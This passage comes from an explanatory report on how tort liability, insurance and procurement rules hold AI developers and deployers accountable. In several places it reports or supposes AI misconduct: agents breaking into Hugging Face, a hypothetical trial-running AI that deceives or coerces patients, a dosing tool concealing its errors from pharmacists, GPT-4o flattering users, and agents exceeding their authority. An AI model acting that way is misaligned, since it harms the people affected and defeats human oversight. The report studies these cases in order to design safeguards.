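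Companies cannot claim under it for their own losses either. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Even if the new rules had applied then, Hugging Face could not have used them to recover its costs. After the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should answer for harm that AI agents cause in testing, before commercial release.

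### The failures that liability deters

Liability works best when an identifiable person suffers a traceable harm. Moffatt had a screenshot, a receipt and a refusal by email. A company that expects claims like Moffatt's will correct its chatbot, because each error costs it money and the evidence is easy to find.

Liability works much less well when a harm spreads over many people. Suppose 100 patients in a large hospital system would have died of kidney failure this year anyway, and the dosing tool causes ten more deaths. Nobody can tell from the tool's records which ten it caused. For each of the 110 families, the chance that the tool was responsible is about 9%. Civil courts ordinarily require a claimant to show that her account is more likely true than not, so each family loses, and the company pays nothing for the ten deaths. The new European presumptions might help the families if they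 could first prove that the tool was defective, but the company would respond by pointing to the same 9%.

Other harms have no plaintiff, and Weil gives election interference and misinformation as examples. He also describes a developer that publishes information about its system, which lets competitors catch up and pushes them to release products carelessly. If one of those products injures someone, the victim cannot sue the developer that published the information.

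The third weak point is that a loss can exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 million a year, but the developer can't pay more than it has, so its own expected payment is at most $100,000 a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 million a year would be well worth it to society, but the company would spend more on it than it could expect to save.

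The developer here is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages a court awarded, just as a small vendor might be unable to pay a single patient's claim. After an extreme disaster, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

Because of these gaps, lawsuits can be a misleading measure of safety. A developer that responds rationally to liability concentrates on preventing traceable failures, so those failures and the lawsuits over them become less common, even if diffuse harms and the risk of disaster stay the same or grow.

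### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants companies to pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in smaller cases that reveal the larger danger.

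In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and several suffer serious side effects and sue. The developer compensates them for their injuries and also pays for the risk it took by deploying a system that might have deceived people on a far larger scale.

To account for the $10 trillion loss above, punitive damages should make the developer expect to pay $10 million a year. If a related incident that courts can compensate has a 1% chance of happening each year, the damages should be $1 billion per incident. The developer would then be willing to spend $1 million a year to remove both risks.

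Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $10 million a year.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the company's conduct.
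- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose each incident injures one patient, who receives $1 million in compensation. If the yearly chance of an incident is 1%, CT is $10,000, so CP / CT is 100. If there is only one kind of incident, EP equals EA, and the award is 100 times $10 million, or $1 billion, as before.

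The courts would have to estimate N from what a reasonable person in the developer's position could have known when it trained or deployed the system. Weil suggests that experts estimate, for each possible route to disaster, whether the system is capable of taking it and whether it would. An error in these estimates would directly change the award. If the jury puts the probability at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the developer owes $10 billion.

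American law would also have to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the ratio of punitive damages to compensation should rarely exceed single digits. In this example the ratio is 1,000 to one.

Lawyers who take AI risk seriously disagree about how much tort law can do. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use it mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

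### If the company removes only the visible incident

A developer facing this rule could train its system to avoid the kind of deception that patients notice, while leaving its underlying tendency to deceive unchanged. If that reduces the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 0.1%, and the award stays at $1 billion, the developer's expected yearly payment falls from $10 million to $1 million. The catastrophic risk stays the same, but the public sees only a tenth as many of the incidents that might have warned it.

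This objection is decisive against a fixed award but weaker against Weil's formula. When incidents become ten times rarer, CT falls to a tenth, so each award becomes ten times larger. The table shows both versions for the developer with $100 billion in assets, ignoring ordinary compensation.

| Yearly chance of an incident | Incidents per catastrophe | Expected yearly payment with a fixed $1 billion award | Award under the formula | Expected yearly payment under the formula |
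|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1 million | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | $100,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 0.001% | 10 | $10,000 | $1 trillion | $1 million, because the developer can pay only $100 billion |
| Zero | None | Nothing | No award | Nothing |

The formula gives this protection only if the jury reads CT as expected harm, which is how Weil defines it. But Weil later describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. After a single incident, that is $1 million, so CP / CT is 1 and the award is only $10 million. With a 1% chance of an incident, the developer then expects to pay $100,000 a year instead of $10 million, and it can again save nine-tenths of that by making incidents ten times rarer.

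The first reading would be hard to apply because a jury would have to punish a developer with rare incidents ten times as harshly as one with common incidents, for the same injury. The jury would also need to know the true incident rate, and it could not tell from one incident whether that rate was 1% or 0.1%.

To address the problem of cosmetic fixes, Weil proposes that punitive damages depend on whether the same precautions reduce both the risk of the injury and the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the dosing tool sometimes confuses units and sometimes conceals its errors from pharmacists. Better unit checks would not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so patients injured by unit errors would receive no punitive damages. Patients injured by concealment would receive them if the measures that stop concealment in hospitals also make the model less dangerous elsewhere.

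That is the right test, but the ratio EP / EA does not fully apply it. The ratio divides the punitive damages among different kinds of injury. When there is only one kind, the ratio is always 1, however loosely that injury is connected to the catastrophe, so a court would need a separate rule to decide whether the connection is close enough. The connection also depends on which precaution the company chooses. Honest retraining might reduce the risk of both the visible injury and the catastrophe, while a filter that blocks suspicious messages might reduce only the risk of the visible injury, and the filter is likely to be cheaper.

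Weil concedes another limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Punitive damages can influence a developer only if it expects warning shots to be much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, the damages can address a harm 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm. If there are only ten, the damages probably cannot motivate developers to reduce the most extreme risks. As the table shows, the award in that case grows to $1 trillion, and the developer goes bankrupt long before paying it. If warning shots turn out to be that rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

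## Check what insurers cover, exclude and ask for

Most companies that fear a lawsuit carry insurance, so their decisions depend on what an insurer would pay as well as what a court might award. If the hospital's insurer agrees to cover the dosing tool, the hospital can pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the risk that most worries the lawyer. If the insurer refuses, the hospital must either risk losing $5 million of its own money or leave the tool switched off. An insurer can also demand evidence before anyone uses a system, whereas a court examines the system only after it has hurt someone.

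### From questionnaire to refusal

Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds without approval, and applies for insurance cover. Trout and colleagues describe what a thorough underwriter would do, in a paper that is partly a proposal for how insurers should work.

The underwriter first uses a questionnaire to ask whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how open-ended its task is. Some questions test the people in charge. For example, the shop's AI manager might have to explain the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted messages, see private data, and contact outsiders or make important changes. If an agent does all three, a customer's message could trick it into sending out other customers' data.

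The underwriter also asks for test results, incident logs and the procedure for reporting near misses. A shop that wants cover may therefore start recording near misses it used to ignore, though probably only the insurer will see the log.

Applicants sometimes answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so the next step is to test the agent. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent ordinary requests and count its errors. In red teaming, they pose as hostile customers and try to make it do as much damage as possible. If several agents work together, testers can also corrupt the output of one and see whether the others catch the fault or pass it on.

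The results feed into the price. Trout and colleagues suggest this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time someone uses the system, and exposure is the number of uses. Together they give the expected loss. The next three factors adjust it for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many policyholders claim at once. The formula leaves out the insurer's running costs. With invented figures, it works like this:

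| | Refund agent | Dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | $500 | $5 million |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Uses per year | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Factor for system and safeguards | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Factor for sector | 1 | 1.5 |
| Factor for accumulation | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Premium at a 20% profit margin | $12,500 | $468,750 |

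The dosing tool saves the hospital $1 million a year, so the hospital would still gain after paying the premium, but the tool's failure rate is hard to establish. If the refund agent handles about 30,000 test conversations without an error, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Showing that the dosing tool fails no more than once in a million uses would take about three million orders without an error, and someone would have to know the right dose for each. If testers stop at 30,000 orders, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, which would mean an expected loss of $25 million a year. Insurers can therefore use tests to price frequent, low-cost failures long before they can price rare, serious ones.

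An insurer that is unsure what to charge can change the terms. It might set a low limit, require a pharmacist to approve every dose, or exclude errors from the underlying model. It can also reward good safeguards with lower premiums. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. If none of this is enough, the insurer refuses to provide cover.

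Most AI agents have never been through such a process. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, often for systems the insurer has probably never asked about. Insurers therefore filter far fewer uses than the procedure suggests.

Underwriters may also be too confident. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, nearly half of the members surveyed thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. The consulting firm Deloitte's figure of one in five businesses with mature governance of agents suggests that fewer do. The two figures are not directly comparable, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and Lloyd's underwriters may have picked better-run customers. Trout and colleagues doubt that this selection explains the whole gap. Underwriters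 who have never asked about AI also have little basis for confidence.

### Three endorsements that take AI out of ordinary policies

A commercial general liability policy covers a business against claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as libel. Many American insurers base theirs on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements (policy amendments) that remove cover for generative AI. The trade magazine Carrier Management published Verisk's description of them.

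| Endorsement | Cover it removes | Example of a claim that loses cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Shelving installed to an AI-written plan falls on a visitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work | A roof designed with AI collapses after the builder has left |

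The exclusion's wording is broad. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that generative AI here means any machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses. The exclusion applies if the injury arises out of generative AI. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate could find that a later claim over the whole project has no cover, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, published by the trade outlet Insurance Business.

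These endorsements don't affect the misquoted refund, because a general liability policy would not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss anyway. They matter much more when AI causes physical harm. A hospital would usually claim on its professional liability policy after a wrong dose, but the tool's vendor could lose its cover for the patient's injury. This gives vendors another reason to sell to shops before hospitals.

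Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Carrier Management, it reportedly applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

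#### How far they have spread

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota.

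The count does not show how many businesses have lost cover. Each record is for one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can presumably account for 40 records. Filing a form also only gives the insurer permission to use it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that a filed exclusion may not yet be in any policy. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

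Insurers have reason to avoid broad exclusions, which make a policy harder to sell. Customers can also ask an insurer to remove an exclusion. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that their success can depend on how important they are to the insurer, which favours large companies. Even if one policy has the exclusion, a business's cyber or property policy may still pay when an AI failure interrupts its work, according to Jones Day (2026). The count leaves out most insurers that operate outside the state filing system, so the number of exclusions in use could be higher or lower.

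### Policies that name AI losses

Some insurers exclude AI from old policies, while others sell affirmative coverage for it. The oldest well-known product is Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018. An AI vendor guarantees its customers that a model will perform at a certain level, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The product is meant mainly for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the model's training data.

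Newer policies cover a wider range of errors. The specialist insurer Armilla launched one in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties the cover to an audit against its own standard. Other products are narrower. Coalition, a cyber insurer, pays for the response to a deepfake, such as a faked video of an executive, but recovering money sent to the fraudster may depend on the company's crime policy.

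Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a new policy for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. The policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output, among other events. It may cover money the agent sent to the wrong place, and claims by people injured because someone relied on the agent's output.

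Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest AI deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover as the $50 million now available, and they call current products expensive and often narrow. For contractors, Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-approved insurer that restores the cover the ISO endorsements remove. Businesses that lost cyber cover under their general policies in earlier years could buy a separate cyber policy.

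### Fifty-five threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed map of this market. It has a grid of 1,430 cells, which pairs 55 threats, from invented answers to hijacked agents, with 26 insurance items: 14 products that name AI, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each cell from insurers' websites, regulatory filings and press reports, using language models to help find and check sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code for any cell still in dispute.

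| Position in public sources | Cells | Share of all cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by name or by clear wording | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The grid measures what insurers advertise. If a product page listed invented answers, the coders marked them as covered, even if the contract contained conditions that would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the 52.7% as an upper limit. They had no data on paid claims because no seller of these AI products had published its loss record.

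The cells also do not show how many customers have each kind of cover. AIUC's single product accounts for 44 of the covered cells. ISO's general liability endorsements account for only three excluded cells, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captures. Yet any American insurer that uses ISO forms can adopt those endorsements. Covered cells outnumber excluded ones, but this does not mean that more businesses have AI cover than lack it.

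The grid is more useful for comparing threats. Eight products cover invented answers, but none covers "shadow AI" (staff use of AI that the employer has not approved), and several exclusions apply to it. If the tired doctor's private chatbot contributes to a wrong dose, the hospital may have no insurance that clearly pays.

Leung and colleagues also describe a companion paper that compares the cover with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products cover model drift, which does not appear in the incident data, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may have misjudged demand, but drift may also be missing from the data because when a model becomes slightly less accurate each month, there is no single event to report. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence that drift is harmless.

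### Why one fault worries insurers more than many

An insurer can predict its losses when its customers fail independently. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. It can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million, and will almost never pay more than $13 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect that causes this loss at every business in the same year. The average yearly loss is still $10 million, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion.

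The AI market is closer to the second case than an insurer would like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments by businesses that connect their own software to a provider's model. This share excludes staff who open a chatbot in a browser. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A single appeal ruling could also raise the liability of every deployer.

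A mild version of this happened in 2025, when OpenAI changed the behaviour of a model that many other companies relied on. It updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and could reinforce their delusions.

According to Trout and colleagues, there is some protection because providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but much less well when the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because no one knows to switch. For example, a dosing tool that began to confuse units after an update could affect hundreds of hospitals before any pharmacist suspected the model.

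Insurers mostly manage accumulation risk by keeping limits low and excluding losses that come from the provider's model. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers a model failure across many policyholders. A hospital might therefore fail to get cover for a good dosing tool because its insurer already covers 500 other customers that depend on the same model, and the refusal would not be evidence against the tool.

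Excluding the provider's faults also makes it harder to learn the cause of a failure. To apply the exclusion, the insurer has to work out whether the error came from the model or from the way the hospital set it up. That can mean running the same request through the model without the hospital's setup and checking the hospital's instructions and data, which is often impossible without good logs. The hospital gets paid only if the fault was its own, so it has a reason to blame its own settings, while the insurer has a reason to blame the model. If they settle on the hospital's account, they may record a fault that other hospitals share as a local mistake.

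### Whether an exclusion stops a use or leaves it uninsured

An exclusion can stop a use of AI only if someone reads it in time. A hospital's risk manager who finds one at renewal will tell the committee, which may well postpone the dosing tool for another year, leaving no failures to record. A builder with six employees may receive the same exclusion, not read it, and keep using AI for estimates. Failures then still happen, but no insurer has examined the use and none will pay for the losses.

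Kenneally thinks the second case is common. She told Hinton that most companies have not bought AI policies and have lost protection "unbeknownst to them". Her company would gain if insurers examined AI more closely, but others describe the same problem. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns of "quiet" erosion of coverage through revised definitions and narrower readings, which policyholders may discover only when they make a claim. Rosanes reports that large construction companies employ people to follow such filings, while small contractors depend on their brokers.

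No source counts the projects that companies cancelled because of an exclusion. Contractors, the group that Rosanes describes as losing cover, provide some indirect evidence. In an industry survey, 38% of them reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. If exclusions had stopped many contractors from using AI, this figure would probably not have doubled while the exclusions were spreading. But contractors used AI mainly for estimating costs and managing bids, and the survey does not show what would have happened without the exclusions. It is also weak evidence about hospitals, which are more likely to have a risk manager and have more to lose.

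When an insurer excludes an AI use, it is likely that organisations that already review AI carefully will avoid that use and others will go ahead uninsured. Exclusions are therefore a poor way to reduce harm, because the uses that go ahead are the ones that haven't been carefully reviewed.

The exclusion also affects what becomes known after a failure. A builder who knows about it has a reason to leave AI out of his claim and blame an ordinary miscalculation. If he can't pay and has no insurance, the injured customer's lawyer may decide that a lawsuit isn't worthwhile. Some disputes will make failures more visible, because a company that sues its insurer over an AI exclusion has to describe in court what the AI did. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that no leading case had yet shown how courts would read these clauses.

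The small number of claims so far is therefore hard to interpret. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). AI may have caused few insured losses, or insurers may have paid for AI failures that were recorded as something else. In the same report, another Marsh executive, Nick Studer, said it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses.

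### When insurance reduces harm: Trout's two steps

Insurance can reduce harm only if insurers more than offset moral hazard. Trout proposes two steps for judging whether they will. The first is to look for distortions that make companies careless even without insurance, such as too few assets to pay for a disaster, a race for market share, the hope of a government rescue, or overconfident founders. The more of these distortions there are, the more an insurer could do to make companies careful. The second step is to ask whether the insurer can overcome moral hazard. That depends on the policyholder, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete.

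Suppose a vendor can spend $100,000 on better unit checks that remove a 10% chance of a $5 million loss. A vendor with plenty of money and no insurance would buy them, because they save it $500,000 on average. If it then bought full insurance at a price that did not depend on the checks, it would have no financial reason to keep them. An insurer that made the checks a condition of cover would only get the vendor to keep checks it would have bought without insurance.

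A vendor with only $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the checks save it just $50,000 on average, and without insurance it skips them. An insurer that covers the full $5 million would save $500,000 on average, so it has a strong reason to require them. In this case, insurance makes patients safer. But the vendor has little reason to buy the policy, because most of the loss would fall on others. It may do so only if the hospital refuses to deal with uninsured suppliers.

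Trout concludes that insurers can do most about catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers already punish small product failures and leave insurers little to add there. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but current policies cover catastrophes least, because of low limits and exclusions. Trout accepts that insurers will not fill this gap without government action, and proposes a narrow insurance mandate.

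His employer, AIUC, sells the $50 million policy and the audit that goes with it. He did the research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it. AIUC staff did help write the more recent paper with his colleagues, so its optimism about the market deserves more caution than its account of the market's problems.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Cyber risk, like AI risk, changes quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers largely failed to make their cyber customers safer, and that many AI risks will be even harder for them to manage.

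American states required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers could understand the risk of data breaches and at first covered little else. Later, when insurers had their own claims to study, criminals changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They used long questionnaires that might show whether a company required a second proof of identity at login, but not whether it had set the system up properly. Most premiums depended on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Closer inspection would have helped, but brokers and customers resisted it, and insurers that insisted on it could lose business to competitors.

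Finally, insurers lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Their claims files did not always record which safeguards a customer had, partly because lawyers sometimes kept those details out. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers often helped customers limit their liability without lowering their risk. They expect the same with many AI systems, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

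#### Tests in place of a loss history

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data. Nobody could stage reactor accidents to estimate how often they would happen, but testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and as often as they like. Insurers also already know what copyright lawsuits cost. He accepts that the speed of change is a problem, and wants insurers to keep testing throughout the policy.

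Nuclear insurance gives his reply some support. Insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one per 20,000. So insurers can sometimes price the risk of a rare disaster from very little history. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, while an AI model may change several times during a one-year policy.

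Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections. As further evidence, Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently pays out a smaller share of its premiums in claims than the market does, and that its lead grew during the ransomware surge. They also cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while cyber losses across the economy rose by 250%.

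Neither finding shows that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer also pays out a smaller share of its premiums if it charges more, covers less or picks customers who are less likely to claim. The German businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. A stronger test would compare similar companies before and after an insurer required a particular safeguard. AI insurers also couldn't simply copy the controls that cyber insurers now require, because Kenneally found that those controls would have done little against most of the AI incidents she studied.

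Trout finally argues that even a crude price helps, because a premium that rises with a company's use of AI gives the company a reason to use less of it. It does, but it discourages careful and careless hospitals alike. Such a premium would delay uses of AI without making them safer, and the public record would show fewer failures simply because fewer people were using AI.

Tests can make up for much of the missing loss history for the refund agent. Its errors are common enough to count, and the insurer can check its estimate against real claims within months. The dosing tool needs far more tests to reach the same confidence, and those tests must resemble conditions on the ward. For example, an insurer that had relied on Epic's validation of its sepsis tool would have set its price too low.

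Even a good test adds to public knowledge only if someone publishes the result. If the insurer's testers find that the dosing tool confuses milligrams with micrograms, the insurer can protect itself completely by refusing cover. The vendor can then approach another insurer, perhaps one that asks only for a questionnaire.

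## Check what buyers demand before they purchase

An organisation buying an AI tool can demand evidence, as an insurer can, and can also run the tool on its own work before paying. But many of the documents buyers ask for would look the same whether or not the tool worked.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to renewal

Suppose a chain of 12 hospitals wants to buy the dosing tool. Its procurement office sends the vendor 200 questions, and the vendor's sales staff answer most of them from a file of earlier replies. They can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for unit errors?" even if the tool failed its last test. If the office asks for the test itself and the number of wrong doses, a bad result is much harder to hide. At every later step, the office has a similar choice between asking for assurances and asking for evidence.

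| Step | What could reveal a failure | What mostly produces paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Asking for past test results and known faults | Yes-or-no questions about policies |
| Certificates | A test report on the version for sale | A certificate for the vendor's procedures |
| Security review | Trying to break into the tool | Collecting the vendor's security policies |
| Trial | Running the tool on the hospitals' own past orders | A demonstration with cases the vendor chose |
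| Contract | Rights to logs, fault notices and repeat tests | A promise to follow industry practice |
| Renewal | Counting how often pharmacists corrected the tool | A form confirming that nothing has changed |

The security review doesn't test for the kind of failure that worries pharmacists. Testers could spend two weeks trying to steal patient records and find no way in, without checking whether the tool confuses milligrams with micrograms.

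The trial is the step most likely to expose a wrong dose, provided the fault is common. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 orders has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 orders, but would cause about five wrong doses in a year of 50,000 orders.

The contract determines whether the hospitals can repeat the trial later. Its liability caps affect who pays for a wrong dose, but they don't help the hospitals detect one.

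When the contract comes up for renewal, the hospitals have a year of suggested doses and pharmacists' corrections, which may be the best evidence anyone has about the tool. The vendor may also have changed the underlying model several times, in which case the original trial is out of date. But the pharmacists are used to the tool, and replacing it would mean another round of reviews, so the procurement office has a reason not to examine the evidence closely.

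### What the certificates test

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's management system for AI. To be certified, a vendor needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. An outside auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the vendor follows its own procedures.

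The standard sets no maximum error rate for a product. A vendor that records a unit error and schedules the repair for next spring may still be following its procedures. The certificate still has some value, because a company that logs complaints is more likely to notice a pattern in them. But the hospitals also need evidence about the tool itself, because the certificate only assesses the company.

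AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the insurance company AIUC, requires tests of the system as well as checks on the company. At least once a quarter, testers try to make the agent invent answers, leak data or take actions it should not. This is closer to what the hospitals need, but a general test of agents need not include drug doses, so an agent could pass and still misplace a decimal point in a dose.

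Under both standards, the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails many vendors may lose business to a more lenient competitor, although accreditation bodies check the auditors and limit how lenient they can be. AIUC has another reason to be strict, because it can lose money on an agent that it also insures, but it gains when more vendors want the certificate.

Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in their procurement requirements. Doing so would benefit Trout's employer. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Like the comparison with nuclear reactors, this one applies less well to AI because a model may change soon after it is tested.

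### The American federal rules

A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have to follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Most of these rules are in two memoranda from April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it, and applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025.

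The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

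OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis and treatment, so the dosing tool would be high-impact unless an official documented why it was not. Having a pharmacist approve every dose would not automatically exempt the tool, though the hospital could argue that the pharmacist's judgment is the real basis for the dose. M-25-22 paraphrases the definition as "the primary basis", which would make that argument easier, but it refers to M-25-21 for the meaning.

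#### Testing and monitoring

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Like the hospital manager, that official has a personal reason to refuse. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. If the tool doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

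OMB's purchasing rules, M-25-22, require agencies to conduct independent evaluations with data they have defined themselves, and say the vendor should not have access to that data. Otherwise, a vendor could train its tool on the test questions. But M-25-21 lets an agency that can't access the model give its evaluation data to the vendor and collect the results. The veterans' hospital would learn more if it ran the orders through the tool itself, without revealing the correct doses.

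Some uses are exempt from some or all of these requirements. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Neither memorandum applies to AI in national security systems, so some of the government's most dangerous uses follow other rules.

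#### The contract clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, added a clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a deviation from GSA's regulations, meaning that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Under the clause, the government may test a model for truthfulness, safety and bias, among other things, and suspend its use at any time.

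A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse. A hospital with 50,000 orders a year would process nearly 1,000 in that week. The rule also depends on the contractor noticing the decline, which it may not do if it rarely tests the model.

The clause also has a 72-hour deadline, but that deadline applies to material violations of the clause itself, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause mainly protects government data, so a wrong dose would not necessarily count as a violation.

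Advance notice would help more if the buyer could use the time to repeat its trial. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the June draft called for 30 days' notice before a contractor switched model providers. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that GSA's clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends the same structure for private contracts.

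### What the public can learn about rejected tools

Federal agencies publish more about their AI than most companies do. M-25-21 requires most agencies to post an inventory of their AI uses every year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, or state that they have none.

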